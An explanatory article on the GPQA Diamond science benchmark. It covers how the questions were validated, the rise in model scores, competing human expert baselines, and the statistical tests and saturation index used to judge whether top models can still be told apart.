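# Why Static Science Benchmarks Such as GPQA Saturate, and What They Fail to Measure About Discovery

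## What GPQA is and how its scores rose

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven co-authors published it in November 2023 as a test for language models. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions correctly. The best models of autumn 2026 correctly answer about 96% of the subset that most testers use. People often use such scores to judge how good a model is at science, though answering a settled question is different from discovering something new. In *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), OpenAI called the novel discoveries that a model helps to generate the most important benchmark of its scientific ability.

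In AI research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In AXRP's *47* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Rein described how researchers give a model the tasks and count how many it completes. A new benchmark is usually too hard for the models available at the time, but scores climb as developers improve their models, until little remains to gain. GPQA is a static benchmark, meaning that every model gets the same fixed questions, with answers settled in advance. This makes it cheap to run and lets researchers compare models released years apart. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects published scores, tracks 238 models.

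### Why the questions had to be hard to look up

In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein named scalable oversight as a major motivation for GPQA. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. For example, a historian checking a model's answer to a chemistry question usually can't spot a mistake that a chemist could, and needs another reason to trust the answer.

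This was hard to study in 2022 because no AI system yet broadly exceeded its supervisors' abilities. Anthropic got around this by choosing tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems cannot. A non-specialist works with the unreliable AI system to try to reach the right answer, and researchers check the result against the specialists' answer.

An experiment of this kind needs questions with two properties that are hard to combine. Specialists must agree on the answer so that the supervisor's judgment can be checked. A clever outsider must also be unable to find the answer, because a supervisor who can look it up no longer depends on the model. "Google-proof" describes this second property, meaning that a question stays hard for a skilled person from another field even with free use of the web. On GPQA, experts scored about 65% and such non-experts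 about 34%.

Some researchers still use the questions for their original purpose. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws on GPQA and two other question sets for an experiment in which AI models act as the experts and less capable judges oversee them. It keeps only the questions on which the expert models disagreed without being prompted to, 620 instances in all. Most people, though, know GPQA as a capability benchmark. Tim Scarfe, who conducted the Transcript Desk interview, introduced it as one that every major AI lab uses.

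### The question set

GPQA has three nested question sets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and a "Diamond" subset of 198. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so random guessing scores 25% on average, the baseline *USA* gives.

Nearly all the scores that developers publish are for Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the results page of a company that tests models independently, a question qualified for Diamond if the expert validators (people who answer a question they did not write) got it right and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule threw out questions that the experts missed, whether those were faulty or just very difficult. Diamond is therefore closer to the easiest part of GPQA for experts, although people often call it the hardest, which it is for non-experts.

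Specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate wrote the questions, which are text only. Some call for a calculation from stated quantities. Others require the solver to follow a chain of reactions to its product, or to pick the explanation that fits a set of biological facts. Most take several steps. Researchers generally avoid printing the questions because any that appear on the open web can end up in the training data of a later model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) neither reproduces nor paraphrases any of them for this reason.

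A Diamond score mostly reflects physics and chemistry, because biology makes up only about a tenth of the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports majority-vote scores by subject. A majority vote makes each answer either right or wrong, so the percentages fit only certain question totals. The biology scores of three models (63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%) match 12, 14 and 13 right out of 19. The chemistry scores fit a total of 93 and the physics scores a total of 86, and the three totals add up to 198, the number of questions in Diamond.

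### Accuracy and the correction for guessing

The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. On Diamond, each question is worth about half a percentage point.

A program grades the replies. Vals AI instructs the model to reason step by step and end with a set phrase containing the letter of its chosen answer. The program finds that phrase and compares the letter with the answer key. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct letter gets full credit even if the argument for it is wrong. A correct answer can also get no credit. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, gives no points for a reply in the wrong format, so a weak model can score below the 25% expected from guessing.

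Because guessing earns something, raw accuracy overstates what a test taker knows. The standard correction starts from a simple picture. Suppose someone knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

The correction lowers the non-experts' score from 34% to 12%, the experts' from 65% to 53%, and GPT-4's from 39% to 19%. The experts' score goes from about twice the non-experts' to more than four times as high. The correction has little effect on scores near the top, where 96% becomes about 95%.

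The formula assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or has no idea, which is rarely true of people or models. Someone who can always rule out two options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average. The formula then puts k, the share of answers known, at one third, even though this person knew none outright. A tempting wrong option makes k too low, because people with partial knowledge choose it and accuracy on the unknown questions falls below 25%. The correction is useful only for seeing how much of a low score could be luck. Published scores are almost always raw accuracy, as are the ones below unless the text says otherwise.

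### From 39% to 96%

OpenAI reports GPT-4's November 2023 score of 39% without naming the subset, so it is only roughly comparable with later Diamond scores. Vals AI ran all its tests on Diamond, which gives a more consistent baseline. In those tests, GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, scored 30.56%, not far above guessing, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.25%.

The largest single jump came on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 77.3% on a single attempt, against 50.6% for GPT-4o in OpenAI's own runs. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score only to 78.0%. This method removes random slips, so o1 must have made most of its remaining errors fairly consistently. Physics improved most, from 59.5% to 92.8%, while chemistry rose from 40.2% to 64.7%. Biology rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%,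 a difference of one or two questions.

OpenAI had also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. The company said this meant only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

Scores then rose more steadily. Vals AI measured OpenAI's o3 at 84.09% and GPT-5 at 85.61%. In late September 2025, Rein thought GPQA was mostly saturated or pretty close to it. That December, OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2, and Vals AI measured 91.67%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, then scored 95.45% in Vals AI's runs, equivalent to answering 189 of 198 questions correctly.

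The next increase was small. The Next Web (2026) reported on September 4 that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra to users in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.0% for the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports similar scores from independent testing, 96.3% and 96.1% at two reasoning-effort settings. According to LLM Reference, Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and got 96.4%, which corresponds to about seven wrong answers.

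| Date of score | Model | Accuracy | After the guessing correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | 19% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 70% | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | 89% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 95% | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | 95% | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |

The 96.4% still appears to be the record. Of the 25 highest scores on LLM Reference's list, only one is from November 2026, and that is Ornith-1.5-397B's 92.8%.

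Smaller and cheaper models now score almost as high as the leading ones. In Vals AI's runs, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 88.89%, more than GPT-5, though its 27 billion parameters make it tiny by current standards. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.44%, a point above Claude Opus 5, which costs more than six times as much per word of input.

Testers have begun to drop GPQA. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it. Artificial Analysis still has a page for it but does not include it among the nine tests in its current overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Epoch AI credits GPQA with remarkable staying power but now considers it clearly saturated, which means roughly that the top models' scores are too close together, and too near the highest attainable score, for the test to distinguish the models.

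### Developers' own scores against independent runs

Many of these figures come from the companies that built the models, which have reasons to prefer high scores. To check them, Epoch AI took eight models released between 2023 and 2025, the best it had tested from each of eight developers, and compared each published Diamond score with the score from its own run. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, a measure of statistical noise that ranged from 2 to 3.2 points.

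| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's run | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, or even close, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

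That seems right for large exaggerations. The test could not reliably detect small ones, because a published score had to be off by roughly four to six points to register. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. One of the two exceptions is the score for Mistral, which had published none of its own, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high.

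Such a tilt would not require dishonesty, because scores depend on how long a tester lets the model reason. In Epoch AI's runs, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored from about 85% at low effort to 93% at maximum, and the model's developer reported 93.5%. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra lists each model's best score at any effort level, and picking the best of several noisy results raises the score slightly. Settings may also explain the widest gap in the score history above, where o1 scored 77.3% in OpenAI's runs at the maximum reasoning setting and 73.23% in Vals AI's. Sometimes the developer's figure is the lower one. OpenAI lists its GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, while Vals AI measured 95.20%.

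In 2025, Epoch AI's scores for eight models ranged from 51% to 87%, so a point or two made little difference. By October 2026, the five best scores on LLM Reference's list were within one point of each other.

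## How experts and non-experts set the human baseline

Developers and journalists usually put a model's GPQA score next to a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Rein and his colleagues originally paid people to try GPQA's questions to check that the answers were sound and hard to look up. Readers then took the resulting percentages as the human baseline. Later comparisons used other people and other subsets of the questions, and at least three figures now circulate as the expert score, ranging from 65% to 81%.

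### From a draft question to an accepted one

A specialist wrote each question and supplied the answer. Another specialist in the same field tried to answer it without seeing the key, then commented on it. The writer could revise the question in response, and one more expert attempted the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web.

GPQA's builders expected each question to take roughly two hours of paid work: 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each of the two expert validators and 20 for each of the three non-experts. Checking therefore made up about three quarters of the expected time. The non-experts spent much longer than 20 minutes per question, averaging over 30 according to Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, and over 35 according to the builders. Some were interested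 in the problems, and all could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

The writers revised their questions only once, between the two expert attempts, so any fault the second validator noticed stayed in. For example, the first validator of a quantum computing question got it wrong, admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that the wording applied a mathematical term to the wrong kind of object and suggested a correction, but it was too late to revise. A physicist who read the question after its release could still work out which option the writer had in mind. Faults that survived validation limit the highest score anyone can reach.

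### What 65%, 74% and 34% are evidence for

Across all 546 questions in the extended set, the expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. When a specialist who has never seen the key reaches the same answer, that is evidence the answer is objective, but a different answer could mean that either the question or the specialist is wrong. The share of flawed questions is surely lower than the 35% disagreement rate, because the questions are hard and two people in the same subfield can know quite different things.

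To refine the estimate, the builders read every expert response. In about a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the question's writer, the validator later explained their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement adds about 9 points, a quarter of the 35 points of disagreement, and raises agreement to 74%. That figure is an estimate of how often experts agree with the answer key after a chance to reconsider, not a measured test score.

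The adjustment adds back the experts' slips but doesn't subtract their lucky guesses, which matter when each question has only four options. Under the guessing correction described earlier, a score of 65% corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers, with the other 12 points coming from guesses. Those 12 points are a rough estimate, since experts rarely guess blindly, but they exceed the 9 points the builders added. The builders did not measure how often a validator picked the right option for a wrong reason.

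The non-experts' 34% is evidence on whether the questions are hard to look up, but only if the non-experts really tried, because random guessing would make any question look Google-proof. This is why the bonuses and the half hour or more per question are important. With research training, money at stake and access to the whole web, the non-experts scored 9 points above chance.

The evidence is weaker for any single question. Diamond's filter keeps a question if at most one of the three non-experts answers it correctly. When all three guess, a question passes about 84% of the time, so the filter usually keeps questions that are hard for outsiders. But a question that non-experts can solve half the time also passes half the time, so Diamond probably contains some questions that a determined outsider could work out.

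The gap between experts and non-experts doesn't show how much reasoning the questions require, because it would look the same whether the experts were recalling a fact or reasoning from one. Some readers take the gap as proof that the questions demand deep reasoning. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that it shows retrieval of specialist information beyond what a search engine can manage, so the experts may do better simply because they know more. That objection is right about the gap, but it doesn't establish that the questions need no reasoning, and the validation wasn't designed to measure how much they need.

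### Three expert scores for Diamond

All of these figures describe the full collection, but people nearly always compare them with model scores on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of the tests the company runs, gives both the 65% for experts and the 34% for non-experts as Diamond scores. If at most one of three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, their average cannot be higher than 33.3%, so the 34% cannot be right. The 65% does not apply to Diamond either, because Diamond leaves out most of the questions that experts missed.

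A second expert score comes from the people with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for its comparison with o1. They scored just under 70%, according to a Nature article that Human Progress excerpts. In its December 2025 announcement of a newer science benchmark, OpenAI compared GPT-4's November 2023 score on GPQA with an expert baseline of 70%. GPQA's builders reported 65% at the time, so the 70% probably comes from the group OpenAI recruited about a year later.

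The highest human baseline cited for GPQA Diamond is 81.2%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* shows it as a line on its Diamond chart, labeled "expert human validators". R&D World reports that the 2026 edition uses the same figure and compares it with 93% for models in 2025.

| Accuracy | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Two expert validators per question | All 546 |
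| 74% | The same people, with slips they recognised counted as correct | All 546 |
| 34% | Three skilled non-experts per question, with the web | All 546 |
| Just under 70% | People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 | Diamond's 198 |
| 81.2% | The original expert validators | Diamond's 198 |

In September 2024, whether o1 outperformed human experts depended on the baseline. Its score of 77.3% was 7 or 8 points above that of the experts OpenAI recruited but about 4 points below that of the original validators. By the end of the year the choice of baseline no longer mattered, because the best 2024 score on Stanford HAI's chart, 87.7%, is above every human figure in the table.

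### Why the validators' own score is too high

The 81.2% comes from the right questions and a careful process, but it is inflated as a baseline for Diamond because the same people's answers decided which questions went into the set. A made-up example shows by how much.

Suppose 90% of experts can answer each question in one half of a collection, and 40% can answer each question in the other half. Experts would average 65% overall, as they do on GPQA. If two experts attempted every question, both would succeed on 81% of the easier questions (0.9 × 0.9) and 16% of the harder ones (0.4 × 0.4). Keeping only the questions both got right would therefore reduce 100 of each kind to 81 easier and 16 harder ones.

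On these 97 questions the two experts have a perfect record, since that is how the questions got in. An equally good expert who has never seen them would be expected to score

(81 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.4) / 97 ≈ 82%.

The rise from 65% to 82% is real, because the surviving questions are easier for experts. The remaining 18 points are luck, because the original pair of experts happened to answer 16 hard questions correctly, and a new expert would miss about ten of those on average.

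Diamond's actual rule is a little looser, because a question could also get in if one expert answered correctly and the other made a clear mistake that could be identified afterwards. Short descriptions of Diamond, including those by Vals AI and Zollicoffer and colleagues, tend to leave this out. The validators' 81.2% score on Diamond is good evidence for the looser rule, since they would have scored 100% if both experts had to be right every time.

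If the 81.2% is a plain average over two validators per question, then both experts were right on about 124 of the 198 Diamond questions, and only one was right on the other 74. So for more than a third of Diamond, the claim that experts agree on the answer rests on one correct response and one acknowledged mistake.

The looser rule reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Suppose the experts in the example above recognise a quarter of their mistakes, about the rate the builders found. The rule then also admits questions with one correct answer and one recognised mistake, which adds 4.5 easier and 12 harder questions on average. On the kept questions, the original experts score 93% and a fresh expert scores about 78%. Other assumptions change the size of the gap, but the original experts always score higher as long as a fresh expert is no better than they are.

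OpenAI's recruits were fresh experts in this sense, and they scored about 11 points lower than the original validators. The selection effect predicts a lower score, but it is unclear how much of the difference it explains, because OpenAI's group may also have been less specialised, less motivated or more rushed. OpenAI's figure of just under 70% is the right kind of number for comparing a model with an expert who is new to the questions, and 81.2% is best read as an upper estimate. However, much less is known about how OpenAI got its figure.

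### Who the "PhD" in "PhD-level" is

OpenAI opened its o1 announcement by saying that the model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. It did not say how many experts it recruited, what fields they worked in, how long they had, whether they could use the web or a calculator, or what it paid them. Each of these could move the experts' score by several points. An expert who gets five minutes and a flat fee may do worse than the same person with an hour and a bonus for each correct answer.

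The most important feature of the human baseline is that, in the original validation, people answered as experts only within their own field. A biochemist with a PhD is a non-expert on a question about quantum mechanics. The 65% therefore combines the scores of biologists, physicists and chemists, and no single person earned it across the whole test. Someone who scores 65% in their own subject and 34% in the other two would average about 44% on an exam split equally between the three. Because a model has to answer questions in every subject, the combined baseline is harder to beat than any one scientist's score would be, and "better than a PhD" understates a model's performance in that respect.

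In other respects, the phrase overstates how well the model compares with experts. The experts answered separately, and a group that confers usually scores higher than its members' individual average. The validation shows some of this, since experts could explain about a quarter of their misses once they saw the question writer's answer. The 78% that Nature quoted for o1 matches its majority-vote score over 64 attempts. No human expert got that many, though the extra attempts barely raised o1's score.

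An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects, such as o1's much higher accuracy in physics than in biology or chemistry. OpenAI didn't break down the experts' results by subject in its announcement. If the experts scored about 70% in every subject, o1 was well ahead of them in physics, about level in biology and behind in chemistry. If they found chemistry hardest, o1 may have been ahead in all three.

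OpenAI itself cautioned that the results "do not imply that o1 is more capable than a PhD in all respects". That seems right, though "PhD-level" is much easier to repeat than this caveat.

### What a good human baseline should report

The most detailed list of what readers need to know about a human baseline is in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. GPQA is not a weapons test, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that much of the standard applies to other domains, and the part on human baselines clearly does.

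To meet STREAM's minimum standard for a human baseline, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications (including the specific field of any "experts"), their scores, the time allowed, and the resources they could use. For full credit, developers should also report how they recruited the participants, how uncertain the scores are, how the human test differed from the model's, what motivated participants to do well, and how long participants actually spent on a typical question.

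The reasons behind the list apply to GPQA too. Small samples give noisy scores, and "expert" has no fixed meaning. People, like models, can underperform when the tester makes little effort to get their best work, which makes the model look better by comparison. McCaslin and colleagues worry that this will overstate the risk in weapons tests, and on a science benchmark it overstates what the model has achieved.

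They also give an invented example of good reporting, in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. That interval includes both the 65% and the 70% quoted for GPQA. So even a baseline that fully meets the standard can leave it unclear whether a model with a similar score is ahead of the experts.

OpenAI's o1 announcement would not meet the minimum, because it gives neither the number of experts nor the time and resources they had. It broke no rule, since it came out eleven months before the standard, but the omissions limit what readers can learn from it. OpenAI was not unusual in this. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked safety reports on three leading models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models.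 When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

Even that repair was imperfect, because on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues flag this mismatch. Comparing a Diamond score with the full collection's 65% has the same kind of problem.

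GPQA's original validation is better documented than OpenAI's comparison. Its builders disclosed roughly what they paid, how they motivated the non-experts, how long the non-experts worked and how many attempts each question got. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators should require similar disclosure from companies that cite a benchmark to claim compliance, covering the credentials and pay structure of the evaluators who designed its hardest questions.

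*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks, including GPQA, against 46 criteria, from the involvement of domain experts to working code and a contact address, with 0 to 15 points for each criterion. One criterion covers reporting a human performance level, and another covers reporting the score from random answering. GPQA averaged 11.0, and the paper counts 10 or more as reasonably good. MMLU, an older and broader multiple-choice exam that developers quoted just as often, came last with 5.5. The scores support GPQA's reputation for care but reveal little about its human baseline, because only one of the 46 criteria concerns it. Reuel and colleagues also say that their checklist sets a minimum standard and doesn't establish whether a benchmark measures what it claims to.

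The better defence of GPQA is how much its builders spent on checking. The project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary, with experts earning almost $100 an hour on average. That is about $220 for each question collected, or $600 for each one that ended up in Diamond. It would have been cheaper to collect questions from the internet or have a model generate them, without anyone trying to answer them blind. Experts were also hard to recruit, because the people who know most about a subject tend to have good jobs already and few need extra income from writing questions. Paying five people to attempt every question, three of whom mostly got it wrong, was an unusually thorough way to build a test in 2023.

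GPQA's builders were paying for good questions, and a good human baseline would have needed a somewhat different design. They allowed about 15 minutes for each expert attempt, less than half the time non-experts spent. That may be enough for a specialist to show that a question is sound, but it is less clearly enough to show the best a specialist can do. So the 65% on the full set may well understate expert ability, even though the 81.2% on Diamond overstates it.

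A new study with fresh experts, known fields, ample time and bonuses for correct answers could settle the matter, but there is little reason to pay for one now. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out a human baseline when less capable models have already scored far above expert level, because readers then learn little from the comparison. GPQA has reached that point, as the best models now score about 15 points above even the highest expert figure.

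## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

A benchmark can stay useful after models outscore people on it. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 both beat the highest human baseline on GPQA Diamond, yet their scores were 7.6 points apart in Vals AI's runs, a gap that two equally good models would show only about one time in fifty. So GPQA could still rank models that had outscored the experts, though by September 2026 it could no longer do so for the best ones.

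*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated. The definition doesn't include human performance, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

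A stagnant benchmark can begin to separate models again. In conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which did so after a breakthrough in how developers built models. A saturated benchmark has little room for this. On Diamond, a perfect model could beat the current record by only about four points, and by less if some answers in the key are wrong.

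Scores on a saturated benchmark don't by themselves show whether models have mastered the task. Models may cluster near the ceiling because they can reliably do what the test was meant to measure, or because the questions are too few or too narrow to expose their remaining weaknesses.

### Chance in a score on 198 questions

Scores have sampling error even though every model answers the same 198 questions, because most people use the scores to judge how well a model answers questions of this kind. Another 198, written and checked the same way, would have produced a somewhat different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. Scores also have prediction noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but only more questions reduce data noise.

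For a test marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

The top three scores in Vals AI's archive are 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.70% for Grok 4.6. The first score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Combining the errors of the first and third scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the gap between them. That gap is 0.75 points, and it would have to be about 4.3 points, roughly twice its standard error, to pass the usual 95% test.

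Counting answers makes the lead look even thinner. Vals AI uses two prompts, one with plain instructions and one that adds five worked examples. A score of 95.20% isn't possible on 198 questions but is exactly 377 out of 396, so the published scores are probably averages over the two prompts. If so, first place is ahead of third by three answers out of 396. (Averaging also makes 2.2 points a slight overestimate of the error, since the formula assumes a single run.)

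The calculation is too cautious in another way, because it treats the models as if each had taken a different exam. They took the same one, and similar models tend to miss the same questions. A paired comparison uses this. It sets aside every question that both models got right or both got wrong, and counts only the ones where they differ. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly, and Δ is the gap between their scores, then

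paired SE = √( (d − Δ²) / n ).

When two models miss 9 and 11 of GPQA Diamond's questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores depends on how many misses they share. If the second model misses every question the first does, they differ on only two questions, and the standard error is 0.7 points. If they share no misses, they differ on 20 questions, and the standard error is 2.3 points, no smaller than without pairing.

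Real models usually fall in between. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that the paired standard error of the gap between two models is typically about the same as the standard error of a single score. For the top scores on Diamond that is 1.5 points, so a lead of about 3 points would be enough to tell two models apart. Averaging over many runs can reduce the required gap further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

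In a single run of Diamond, though, even a paired test can't separate two models that are both close enough to a perfect score. The simplest paired test, the sign test, treats each question that only one of the two models gets right as a coin toss. Six tosses all come out the same way about 3% of the time, and five do so about 6% of the time, so one model has to beat the other on at least six questions for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The current record is about seven wrong answers. Once a model gets only five wrong, no later model can do significantly better in a single run, even with a perfect score.

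A paired comparison requires each model's result on each question, which a leaderboard alone doesn't provide. Even with those results, testers who compare many models can find differences that are due to chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and at a 5% error rate about two of those pairs would look different even if all ten models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting one statistical model to all the results together, and tries the method on six language models and 1,497 questions.

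### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure bunching with a single number that anyone can work out from a public leaderboard. They take the k best models, five by default, and compare the best score s₁ with the k-th best score s_k:

n_eff = √n

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s_k(1 − s_k)/n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s_k) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is 1 when the top models' scores are tied and falls toward 0 as the scores spread out. Values from 0.7 up to 0.9 count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more count as very high. The formula differs from the ordinary standard error only in its first line, which uses the square root of the number of questions as an "effective" number of questions.

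For Diamond, 198 questions become about 14. With the three Vals AI scores above, SE_Δ is 8.2 points, R is 0.09 and S is 0.99. Using the top five scores, the fifth of which is 93.94%, gives an S of 0.97. First and third place are also indistinguishable under the ordinary standard error, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

It matters a lot in other cases. Suppose the two best models score 30% and 20% on a test with 198 questions. The gap is 2.3 ordinary standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in fifty, and most researchers would say the first model is better. Yet the formula gives an SE_Δ of 16 points, an R of 0.62 and an S of 0.68, just short of high saturation. With the real number of questions, S would be below 0.01.

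The difference comes entirely from the effective size, which inflates the standard error by the fourth root of n, a factor of 3.75 for 198 questions and 7 for 2,500. Akhtar and colleagues chose the effective size to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size, not to estimate how noisy scores are. In the table, the values of S for the last five benchmarks come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its formula. The fourth column removes the inflation.

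| Test | Questions | Gap, first to k-th (points) | Gap in ordinary standard errors | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Vals AI, k = 3 | 198 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond, Vals AI, k = 5 | 198 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Invented case, 30% against 20% | 198 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
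| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 0.22 |

Some inflation of the standard errors is justified because the ordinary formula leaves out variation from prompts and grading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, similarly notes that one model's scores from two tests can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

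Ranking the models first also widens the gap. If five equally good models took separate tests of the same kind, the best and worst scores would differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average, just by chance. Without any inflation, a gap that size gives an S of 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the models are equally good.

But the fourth root of n has no empirical basis, and it makes the formula label large tests saturated too readily. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, counts as highly saturated even though its gap would be unusually large between the best and worst of five equally good models. The formula is also inconsistent with the paper's own criterion, which treats top models as statistically alike when R is below 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, has an R of 1.23, so its top models would count as alike. Yet Akhtar and colleagues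 sensibly say it still distinguishes strongly between models.

A second weakness is that S measures only how closely scores bunch together. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of a separate ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench gets an S of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, a result they themselves interpret as stagnation.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to four kinds of task and found the same ambiguity. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing tasks have a lower ceiling because what counts as good writing depends partly on the reader. If that is right, a writing test can be truly saturated at a modest score. But a later generation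 of models could also show that scores had only stagnated, and the index doesn't show in advance which is the case.

The paper lists GPQA Diamond's top five scores from 2025 (87.7%, 85.4%, 84.4%, 83.4% and 82.9%) but gives no saturation index for it. The formula gives 0.88 for 198 questions. The paper's table lists 564 questions for Diamond, perhaps a mistake for the 546 in GPQA's extended set, and using 564 would give 0.80. Both values count as high saturation, even though the best score still had almost nine points to rise. The top scores had bunched together before reaching the ceiling, so the 2025 figure is better described as stagnation. In Vals AI's September 2026 scores, the gap between first and fifth place was 1.5 points, down from 4.8 in the 2025 list.

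### How common saturation is, and what goes with it

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, including age, number of questions, answer format and who wrote the questions.

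Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. This is good evidence that bunched scores are common among the benchmarks developers like to report. But 29 is probably too high a count of saturated benchmarks, because it includes stagnated ones such as LiveBench and some, such as LiveCodeBench, whose top models an ordinary statistical test can tell apart. The scores came from public leaderboards, which differ in their test settings and often omit recent models.

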